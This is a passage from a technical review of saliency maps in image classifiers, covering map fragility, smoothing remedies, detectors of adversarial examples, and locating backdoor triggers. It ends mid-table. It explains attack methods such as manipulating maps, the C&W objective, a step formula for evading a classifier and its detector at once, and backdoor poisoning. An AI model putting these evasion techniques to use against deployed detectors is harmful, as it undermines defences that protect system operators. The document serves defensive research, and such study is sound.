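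When every pixel value was randomly moved up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the map's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Changes chosen to disturb the map had a far larger effect by both measures, while the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence barely changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the highlighted region from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

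The 30% figure overstates how much the maps change. A thousand pixels are about 2% of the image, so two unrelated maps would share only about 20 of them. A pixel also counts as lost if the highlight shifts by a single pixel, which nobody would notice. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures that take account of neighbouring pixels for similar reasons. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random changes mainly disturbed small patches and left the overall shape of the maps much the same, while deliberately chosen changes moved the centre of the map, which a viewer would notice.

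Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a barely altered image can be given almost any saliency map. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another map spell out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. They tested six methods on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs each: the gradient map, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. By SSIM, correlation and mean squared error, the new maps closely matched their targets and the altered photographs closely matched the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. These experiments changed only the photographs, whereas Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, obtained misleading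 Grad-CAM maps by retraining the network.

Guided backpropagation is a surprising entry on this list because its map hardly changed when Nie and colleagues made VGG-16 mistake a panda for a fur hat. Evidently, a map that hardly changes under an attack on the prediction can still be easy to change by attacking the map directly.

### Curvature

Even the function f = max(x₁, x₂) reproduces this effect. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and only x₁ affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). Raising x₂ to 1.01 changes the output to 1.01 and the gradient to (0, 1), because now only x₂ affects the output. The output has changed by 0.01, but all the importance has moved from one pixel to the other. This can happen even when the output stays the same. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give 1.00, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

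On a graph with x₁ and x₂ as axes, the points where f equals 1 form two straight edges that meet in a corner at (1, 1). The gradient is always perpendicular to lines of equal output, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. In a deep network, the images with equal output form a surface in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. If the network uses ReLUs, this surface is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Where the creases lie close together, a change to the image that is too small to see can cross several of them, and the gradient turns at each one.

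For a smooth function, the second derivatives describe how fast the gradient turns. With H for the table of all second derivatives, the Hessian,

change in the gradient ≈ H × change in the image

A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map is the same for every image. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that maps are easier to change when images have more pixels, because many tiny changes add up, as they do in an attack on the prediction. Consistent with this, maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to change than maps for ImageNet photographs.

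Dombrowski and colleagues turned the geometric picture into a bound. They considered networks in which a softplus, a ReLU with a rounded corner, replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βz))

The larger β is, the sharper the corner. If the gradient does not get too close to zero, then for two nearby images with the same output,

change in the gradient's direction ≤ β × C × distance between the images along the surface

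where C depends on the weights. A small β therefore guarantees a fairly stable map. The converse does not follow, since a network with a large β may happen to have stable maps too.

### Whether the fault lies in the map or the model

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. Both gradients in the max example are right, and a map that stayed at (1, 0) after the step would be wrong. *Robust Explainability* (2021) and Baniecki and Biecek's *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also attribute the problem to the network.

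This is a good defence of the gradient map, but the choice of method matters as well. The output of the max function is quite stable, and only its derivative jumps. With a baseline of 0, three methods give these scores:

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.50, 0.51) |

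The Shapley value barely changes because it measures the effect of removing a pixel altogether, and here either pixel alone would produce nearly the whole output. So for a user who wants to know which pixels the output depends on overall, at least part of the instability comes from using a derivative.

The dispute also affects how researchers score stability. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual scores penalise a map for changing when the model's output changes, as a faithful map ought to. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the noisy copies of an image. They therefore compare an image only with similar images that have the same predicted class and a similar logit. Their score ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas an older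 score put Integrated Gradients last for a good CIFAR-10 network and fourth for a bad one. However, they counted logits as similar even when they differed by as much as 5, which with two classes can change a probability from 50% to 99%. The max example also shows that maps can flip even when the outputs agree exactly.

### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a remedy called β-smoothing, which computes the map from a copy of the network that uses softplus in place of ReLU. The original network still does the classifying. For example, the max function can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If softplus with β = 1 replaces the ReLU, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) changes the gradient only from (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502).

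A β of about 1 worked well in the experiments, and lowering β recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs. SmoothGrad had much the same effect, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs one. For a network with a single layer, the two methods are provably equivalent if SmoothGrad uses a particular kind of noise. People who know about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map instead, but this was substantially harder.

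The smoothed map is stable partly because it describes a different function. With β = 1, the smoothed max function outputs 1.69 at (1.00, 0.99), where the original outputs 1.00. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that the gradient map resembles the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP when β is small. This resemblance is worrying because guided backpropagation maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights.

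Kiourti and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off in SmoothGrad, which was the second most stable of their methods but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity measures how well the scores of a set of pixels predict the fall in the logit when those pixels are replaced. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity. Stability alone is easy to achieve. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a stability score that equals 1 when small noise leaves the map unchanged, so a method that produced the same map for every image would score 1.

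Another remedy is to average the maps from several methods. Baniecki and Biecek report that the average is harder to manipulate than a single map, because the attacker targeted only one method. That advantage may shrink if the attacker targets the average.

### Training for stable maps

Engineers can also train the network so that its gradient changes more slowly as the image changes. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that three changes make maps more stable: penalizing large weights, replacing ReLU with softplus, and penalizing the size of the Hessian. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes training that widens the gaps between the scores of different features, rather than limiting how fast the gradient changes. A small shift in scores could swap the top two pixels if they scored 0.51 and 0.50, but not if they scored 0.8 and 0.2.

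Changing how a network is trained can make its maps much more stable. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) gives the median rank correlation between maps before and after a small change to the image. On flower photographs, it was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.96 with adversarial training and 0.996 with a training penalty designed for stable maps. On traffic signs, the figures were 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99. Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarial training made maps more stable on small datasets, but not on larger ones.

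*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) reported that adversarial training can make saliency maps more stable by one measure and less stable by another. The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block added to the network. The block blurs an early layer's feature maps with a Gaussian filter, recombines them and adds the result to the originals. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

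Their first measure was the SSIM between the maps of an image and a noisy copy with the same predicted class. Adversarial training improved it on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further. Their second measure, which they took from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, relates the change in the map to the change in the logits:

instability = largest value, over nearby images, of (relative change in the map) / (change in the logits)

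The table gives results for the gradient map, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity runs from 0, when all pixels score the same, to 1, when a single pixel has the whole score.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST: instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
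| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Gaussian smoothing undid about two thirds of the rise in instability on Fashion-MNIST, four fifths on ImageNette and almost none on CIFAR-10. A median filter did better on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, where instability fell to 10.01 and 2.55, both lower than with ordinary training.

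The rise in instability may partly be an artefact of the formula. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, so it reduces the change in logits, which is the formula's denominator. If the maps of two networks both change by 20% and their logits change by 0.1 and 0.05, the instability scores are 2 and 4, although the maps are equally stable. Relative changes are also large for pixels with saliency values near zero, and sparse maps have more of these. For someone looking at a heatmap, the SSIM result is probably more relevant.

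Smoothing did not generally make the maps less faithful, as measured by ROAD, the variant of ROAR. On ImageNette, the gradient map's score rose from 0.13 to 0.19. But Song and colleagues showed that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score anyway.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network they came from. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's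 and 15% the ordinary network's.

The study did not test whether the students could predict the networks' answers or spot their errors. It used images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the smoothed network makes about twice as many errors on unaltered images as the ordinary one. The maps therefore led people to trust the less accurate network more.

### Consequences for detecting attacks

An unusual map may well be a sign of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports more creases in the direction of an attack than in random directions, so an attack could disturb a gradient map more than noise of the same size. But Ghorbani and colleagues also disturbed maps with random changes that were not attacks. Camera noise and compression could do the same to the maps of photographs that a detector receives, so developers need to measure the false alarm rate on images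 with these harmless changes as well as on clean test images.

Compression can even change the model's answer. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) saved 3,000 photographs in eight ways and ran them through a model that recognises AI-generated images. The median photograph's output changed by only 0.0001, but 33% of the photographs crossed the decision threshold in at least one version. A faithful map should change when the answer does, so a detector that uses such maps to find adversarial inputs could flag a photograph that someone had only saved again.

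A large change in the map also doesn't mean that the prediction is likely to change. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction in which a small step changes the gradient map most with the direction in which it changes the class score most. They describe the two directions as orthogonal, so a step that greatly alters the map may barely affect the prediction.

Coarser maps should cause fewer false alarms. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 93.9% between Grad-CAM maps before and after small changes to 200 bird photographs. However, a detector also needs the map to change under attack, and a map as coarse as 14 by 14 cells may average away a faint attack spread over the whole picture.

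## Detecting perturbations spread over the whole image

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described changes almost every pixel slightly but leaves the object in the photograph the same. If the attack makes a network classify a car as a cat, the saliency map for "cat" is computed from a picture with no cat in it. Several research groups have therefore proposed that a fooled model produces an unusual map, which software could use to detect the attack.

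A detector receives one image and has no clean original to compare it with, so the attacked image's saliency map must differ from the maps of clean images in general, not just from the original's map. The saliency method also matters, since guided backpropagation maps may hardly change under an attack.

### Training a second network to spot attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018), an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR, uses a second network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier and attacked it, which gave them a clean and an altered version of each picture. They computed gradient maps for both versions and stacked each map on its picture as extra channels, so a three-channel colour picture became a six-channel input. They then trained the second network to label these inputs as clean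 or attacked.

On MNIST, the detector was right about at least 99% of both clean and attacked images. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it detected 90 to 94% of the attacked images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 7 to 9% of the clean ones. It did worse when the attacks were weaker than those in its training data. Its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58%, not much better than guessing.

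These results do not show how much the map contributes, because the detector also receives the picture. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the image, without maps or any other access to the model. A simple classifier trained on 51 image statistics, covering properties such as frequency and texture, reportedly detects even new types of attack accurately. A map-based detector is worth its extra computation only if it does better than an image-only detector.

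Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained their detector on SHAP scores for the neurons in the last layer before the logits, rather than for pixels. Each neuron gets a score for every class. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers. The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It was about the same, 0.965 and 0.973 respectively, when they tested the detector on a type of attack they had left out of the training data.

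The SHAP scores may not be what makes this work. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 64 activations, and for a weighted sum of independent inputs the SHAP score is

score of a neuron for a class = weight × (activation − average activation)

If the weight is 0.5, the average activation is 1 and the activation for this image is 3, the score is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. The weights and averages are the same for every image, so the 640 numbers add no information to the 64 activations. The high AUC is good evidence that these attacks cause unusual activations, but a detector might do just as well with the activations themselves.

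### The spread of leave-one-out scores

Yang and colleagues reduce the map to one number. They noticed that leave-one-out scores are more spread out for attacked images than for clean ones, and they measure the spread with the interquartile range (IQR):

IQR = (value with 75% of the scores below it) − (value with 25% of the scores below it)

Here are two invented maps with eight scores each, in ascending order:

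| Image | Scores | IQR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.02 − 0 = 0.02 |
| Attacked | −0.20, −0.08, −0.08, −0.03, 0.04, 0.10, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.10 − (−0.08) = 0.18 |

A quarter of eight scores is two, so the lower value lies between the second and third scores and the upper value between the sixth and seventh. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would flag only the attacked image. The IQR ignores extreme scores, so a clean image can have one very important pixel, like the one with a score of 0.30, without being flagged.

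Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into a region where the model's output is unstable. The softmax probably contributes too, because leave-one-out scores are differences in probability. With two classes, if hiding a pixel reduces the winning class's lead in logits by 0.1, that class's probability falls by about 2.5 percentage points from 50%, but by only about 0.1 from 99%. An attack that stops as soon as the model switches to the wrong class leaves that class with a small lead, which by itself increases the spread of the scores. A clean photograph whose top class has a similarly small lead would have the same effect and could cause a false alarm.

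It also follows that the IQR should miss attacks that make the model confident in the wrong class, and Yang and colleagues report that it does. They produced such attacks with the C&W method, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that gives the wrong class a chosen lead c:

minimize: size of the change + α × max(logit of correct class − highest other logit + c, 0)

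The second term disappears as soon as the wrong class draws level if c = 0, but only when the wrong class is 50 ahead if c = 50. The constant α sets how much weight the lead has relative to the size of the change.

To catch confident attacks, Yang and colleagues extended the method to neurons inside the network. Hiding pixel i changes the output of a neuron n as well as the final probability, so each neuron has its own leave-one-out map:

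score of pixel i for neuron n = output of n for the image − output of n with pixel i hidden

The idea is that an attacked image starts out close to its original and drifts away from it layer by layer, so the middle layers may still show signs of uncertainty when the final layer is confident. The extended method, called ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), computes the IQR for each neuron's map and combines these values with a logistic regression, which needs attacked images for training. The extra maps require no further runs of the network, but leave-one-out already takes a lot of computation because it hides each number in the image in a separate run. That means 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

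The table shows ML-LOO's results against C&W attacks on a 20-layer ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images, with detection rates at three false alarm rates.

| Attack | Attacks used for training | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| High confidence | Mixed confidence | 0.988 | 87% | 94% | 97% |
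| Mixed confidence | Mixed confidence | 0.840 | 25% | 42% | 59% |
| Low confidence | Mixed confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 21% | 34% |

For the mixed attacks, Yang and colleagues varied c so that the model was about as confident about attacked images as about clean ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, their detector then caught 42% of attacked images, compared with 98% for the standard attack. Three rival detectors caught at most 17%. Much of the success against the standard attack may therefore be due to the model's unusual confidence, which one can read from its output without a saliency map.

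Confidence is probably not the whole explanation, since ML-LOO caught 77% of a mixture of weak and strong PGD attacks at the same false alarm rate. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. ML-LOO does not always work well on types of attack it was not trained on. When trained on C&W attacks, it detected 97% of the images from an attack that uses only the model's decisions, but only 14% of those from the single-step fast gradient sign method.

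### Entropy and deeper layers

Another way to reduce the map to one number is its entropy. Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, expected gradient maps of clean photographs to concentrate on the object and those of attacked photographs to be more scattered. With pᵢ for the share of pixels that have the value i, they computed

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

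For SqueezeNet on ImageNet photographs, the average was 15.27 without an attack and between 15.46 and 15.51 with one. The difference is in the expected direction, but averages alone do not show how much the two groups overlap, and the researchers report no detection or false alarm rates.

The formula also measures scatter poorly because it ignores where the scores are in the image, as in the weight test by Hedström and colleagues. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the maximum is log₂ 50,176, or about 15.6, reached when every pixel has a different value. In maps of that size with an average of 15.27, most pixels must have values that few others share, whether or not there was an attack.

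Wang and Gong (2021), in *Adversarial example detection based on saliency map features*, take saliency maps from several layers. They observed that the maps of clean and attacked images differ more in deeper layers, if the maps are not rescaled to a common range. Their detector uses features from all the maps, and they report results comparable to the best detectors of the time. Pictures in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* show a similar pattern in VGG-16, where the early layers are barely affected and errors appear from the middle layers on. This pattern fits the reasoning behind ML-LOO, although ML-LOO uses uncertainty in the middle layers rather than the growing difference itself.

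### Learning what clean maps look like

A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) describes a method that avoids this problem by training only on clean images. The method uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to restore it. An autoencoder restores inputs well only if they resemble its training data.

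Ko and Lim computed the gradient map of every MNIST training image and grouped the maps by the digit the classifier predicted. They then trained one autoencoder for each digit. Each autoencoder compresses a map's 784 scores into 64 numbers, then reconstructs the 784 scores from them. When the classifier labels a new image as a 7, the detector passes the image's map through the autoencoder for 7 and flags the image if the reconstructed map differs too much from the original. Grouping by digit makes the comparison stricter, since a map that would be normal for a 1 may be unusual for a 7.

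With pixel changes of at most a tenth of the range from black to white, the average AUC over the ten digits was 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for two iterative attacks, one of them PGD. These are good results for a detector trained without attacked images. But MNIST is an unusually easy test because its images show only a digit on a black background. Photographs of one class vary far more, so for dogs the autoencoder would have to restore saliency maps for any position and background.

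Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, used photographs to test a detector that also needs no attacked images. It removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and scores each one by how much the probability of the predicted class falls. This is leave-one-out for filters instead of pixels. The prototype for each class is the clean image with the highest confidence. In the ImageNet version, the detector flags an image if its predicted class is not among the five classes whose prototypes have filter scores most similar to the image's.

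Depending on the attack, the method detected between 66% and 100% of attacked ImageNet photographs, but it also flagged 29.8% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 1,000, the false alarm rate was 10.1%. The detection rates include failed attacks. One attack on CIFAR-10 made the model predict the intended wrong class for only 6% of the images, yet the reported detection rate was 88%, so most of the detected images had not been classified as the attacker intended.

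The 100% detection rate was for an iterative attack. After this attack, removing any single filter made practically no difference. One possible reason is that the attack drives the probability of the wrong class so close to 1 that removing one filter barely lowers it. If so, an attacker could make the attack harder to detect by stopping earlier.

### Maps that stay on the object

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, report results that seem to contradict the hypothesis. They attacked a network with 189 ImageNet photographs, using the single-step fast gradient sign method and an attack that repeats it ten times. They then measured the overlap (shared area divided by total area) between the top 15% of pixels in each saliency map and the outline of the object.

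| | No attack | Single-step attack | Ten-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the network | 89.9% | 58.7% | 45.5% |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM | 34.7% | 33.7% | 32.8% |
| Overlap, SmoothGrad | 19.8% | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Overlap, LIME | 24.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

Accuracy fell by half, while the overlap fell by less than two percentage points for every method. However, this does not show that the maps stayed the same, because Nur and Sadat compared them with the outline of the object, not with the maps of the clean photographs. If a map highlights a dog's head before the attack and its hind legs afterwards, the overlap with the dog may be identical even though the two maps share no highlighted pixels. The averages also include the many photographs that the network still classified correctly after the attack.

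The study is therefore weak evidence against detectors such as ML-LOO, which do not compare the map with an outline. It is better evidence against a simpler check that people might make by eye, which is whether the map lies on the object. A network may well respond to the dog both when it identifies the breed correctly and when it mistakes it for another.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Detection rates and AUCs do not depend on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. In the earlier example, with 100 attacks among 100,000 images, a detector caught 95 of the attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 4,995 harmless images, and the share of alarms that are real would be

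95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. The table shows the same calculation, again assuming one attack per 1,000 images, for some of the results above and for ML-LOO on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10, standard C&W attack | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |
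| ML-LOO, CIFAR-100 with a 121-layer network, C&W attack | 7% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Second network given images and maps, ten ImageNet classes, single-step attack | 90% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Removing filters, ImageNet, best detection rate | 100% | 29.8% | 0.3% |

The second row also shows that a detector with a high AUC can miss most attacks when the false alarm rate is kept low. The detector in that test had an AUC of 0.958, but it missed 93% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

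False alarms matter less when a second check is easy, for example when a phone can take another picture, or when attacks are common. If one image in ten is an attack, two thirds of the alarms are real for the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Measuring the false alarm rate requires clean images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) criticise the original evaluation of AmI, a detector for face recognition, because its test set contained only attacked images.

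### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection rates above are for attacks designed to fool the classifier alone. An informed attacker, who knows about the detector, can try to fool both at once. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* describes a standard way to do this, which changes the image in small steps:

step = α × [ (1 − σ) × sign(gradient of the classifier's loss) + σ × sign(gradient of the detector's loss) ]

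α is the size of the step, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two goals. Each loss is high when its network gives the wrong answer. With σ = 0, this is an ordinary attack on the classifier.

If the detector examines a gradient map, its loss depends on the classifier's first derivatives, so the attacker needs second derivatives. For a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can compute the steps on a copy that uses softplus and then test the result on the original. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could produce almost any chosen map while the prediction stayed the same. An informed attacker has the harder task of changing the prediction while keeping the map ordinary, but can also adjust thousands of pixel values, which helps with both.

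None of the detectors described above has a reported test against such an attacker. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* mentions that informed attackers defeated earlier detectors but does not test its own detector against one. Ko and Lim assume an attacker who knows the classifier's weights but uses ready-made attacks on the classifier. Yang and colleagues, Yap and colleagues, and Debbi also use only attacks aimed at the classifier. Wang and Gong's abstract lists several types of attack but does not mention an informed attacker.

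Fidel and colleagues leave the question to future work and note that an informed attack on their detector would not be trivial, because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. This is probably weak protection, since the signature depends only on the 64 activations, which an attacker can differentiate. The attacker would only need to steer these activations towards those of a clean image from the wrong class, which does not require computing SHAP scores.

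### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands informed attackers would be a much bigger achievement than it seems. The proof treats the classifier and the detector as one system that either names a class or rejects the image. The system is robust for a clean image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects the image. From such a system one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

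1. Run the system on the image. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and return the class of that image.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of the attacked image and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of the attacked image. It is therefore within ε of x, where the system never accepts an image under a wrong class.

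Suppose images are points on a number line, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The system accepts −1 to 1 as "cat" and 9 to 11 as "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8, because moving either image that far can't get it accepted as the other animal. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it, but a search within 4 of that point covers 0 to 8 and finds only cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 5, a search within 5 covers 0 to 10 and finds both animals. Detection therefore works at about twice the distance at which the right class can still be recovered. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

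The new classifier can't be run in practice because it would have to search too many images. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by spending unlimited computation on each image. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim about detection at ε should be as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2. In 2021, the best classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data correctly classified 79% of images when attackers could change each pixel by 4/255 of its range. A detector with 90% robustness at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255. The results for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined would imply classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

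The same calculation applies to ML-LOO, which detected 98% of PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.03 of their range (about 8/255), at a false alarm rate of 5%. If these rates held for every attack of that size, the implied classifier would lose at most 7 percentage points of its ordinary accuracy to attacks half as large. A 20-layer ResNet usually classifies about 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which would leave 84%, more than the best robust classifiers achieved in 2021. More likely, the detection rate would fall against an informed attacker.

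This argument is a check on plausibility and does not prove that any particular detector fails. However, many detectors with good published results later failed completely when other researchers designed attacks against them. Conversely, the theorem shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every image that has a neighbour within ε/2 with a different predicted class. This detector is just as impractical to run exactly, and it rejects clean images near the border between two classes.

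Tramèr's result is about the worst attack within a given distance, so it does not apply to a detector that only has to catch people who download a standard attack and don't know about the detector. The published detection rates may be realistic for that purpose if the attacks resemble those tested and the false alarm rate is low enough.

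## Locating adversarial patches and backdoor triggers

An adversarial patch is a small visible pattern that makes a model misclassify images that contain it. A backdoor trigger does the same, but only to a model that an attacker has tampered with, either by adding mislabelled images containing the trigger to the training data or by altering the weights after training. An attacker can print either one and stick it on an object, without access to the image file.

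Saliency maps are better suited to locating patches and triggers than changes spread over the whole picture, where thousands of pixels each contribute a little, leaving no one place to highlight. A patch is confined to one place, and to work on many images it has to outweigh whatever else they show. If "dog" leads "toaster" by 10 logits in one photograph and "car" leads it by 12 in another, a toaster patch that works on both must be able to close a 12-logit gap with its own few pixels.

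*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) tested adversarial patches on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Ordinary patches covered about 8% of the picture but received 76% of the total Grad-CAM score for the false class. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes attention as similarly concentrated on a patch-like trigger, but more dispersed on clean images.

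### How much of a trigger the maps find

A backdoored model responds to a trigger that researchers planted, so they know which pixels a faithful saliency map should highlight. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) made 36 such models and tested seven saliency methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the highlighted region and measured how much the box overlapped the trigger. They then restored the original pixels inside the box and checked whether the model predicted the true class again. The table gives both results for a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner.

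| Network | Gradient map | Grad-CAM | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.54, 73% restored | 0.26, 63% | 0.56, 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26, 56% | 0.16, 100% | 0.57, 97% |
| AlexNet | 0.60, 98% | 0.35, 49% | 0.43, 86% |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap in the table but the best restoration rate. Its region covered the entire trigger and much of its surroundings, which is hard to avoid with a 7 by 7 grid, since each cell covers 1,024 pixels and the trigger only 400. For a defence that has to capture the trigger, a large region is much better than a precise one that misses part of it. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM tended to highlight only a small area inside the trigger, and restoring that area often wasn't enough. In one AlexNet example, the gradient map covered nearly the whole trigger, but the few remaining pixels still fooled the model.

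All these maps need a picture that contains the trigger, which someone checking a model before use does not have. Akhtar and Jalwana, in *Rethinking Interpretation*, tried to avoid this requirement by combining gradients from many images into a single picture of what the model associates with a class. For three tampered VGG-16 models, the picture for the attacker's chosen class contained visible traces of the trigger, such as a Nike logo in the picture for "castle". The result is encouraging, but the study is small, relies on judgment by eye, and covers only visible triggers.

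### SentiNet

SentiNet, a detector that Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, introduced and revised in 2020, uses Grad-CAM to find a suspect region and then tests that region on other pictures. It works as follows:

1. Cut the image into segments along its edges and textures, and run the model on each segment. Keep the two most confident classes other than the model's answer for the whole image.
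2. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the model's answer, and mark everything above 15% of the maximum intensity.
3. Do the same for the two other classes, and subtract their regions from the first. For a face with a trigger in the corner, the map for the false identity may cover both the trigger and the face. Subtracting the region for another identity can remove the face and leave the trigger. The unsubtracted region also remains a candidate.
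4. Paste the contents of the suspect region onto clean test images (100 in the experiments), and count how many the model now assigns to the suspect class.
5. Fill the region with an inert pattern, such as random noise, paste that onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.
6. Compare the two numbers with those of clean images.

The inert pattern is there because a large region can change the model's answer merely by hiding the object underneath. Here are some invented results for three regions:

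| Region | Images that switch to the suspect class | Average confidence with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial patch, 5% of the picture | 95 of 100 | 0.85 |
| Dog's head, 5% of the picture | 8 of 100 | 0.85 |
| Whole dog, 60% of the picture | 90 of 100 | 0.20 |

Only the patch has high values in both columns. Chou and colleagues set the boundary by plotting the two numbers for clean images and fitting a curve along the upper edge of the points. SentiNet flags an image if its point lies too far beyond the curve. SentiNet therefore needs no examples of attacks, unlike most detectors for perturbations spread over the whole image.

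The detection rates below count only attacks that fooled the model.

| Model and attack | Attacks detected | Clean images passed |
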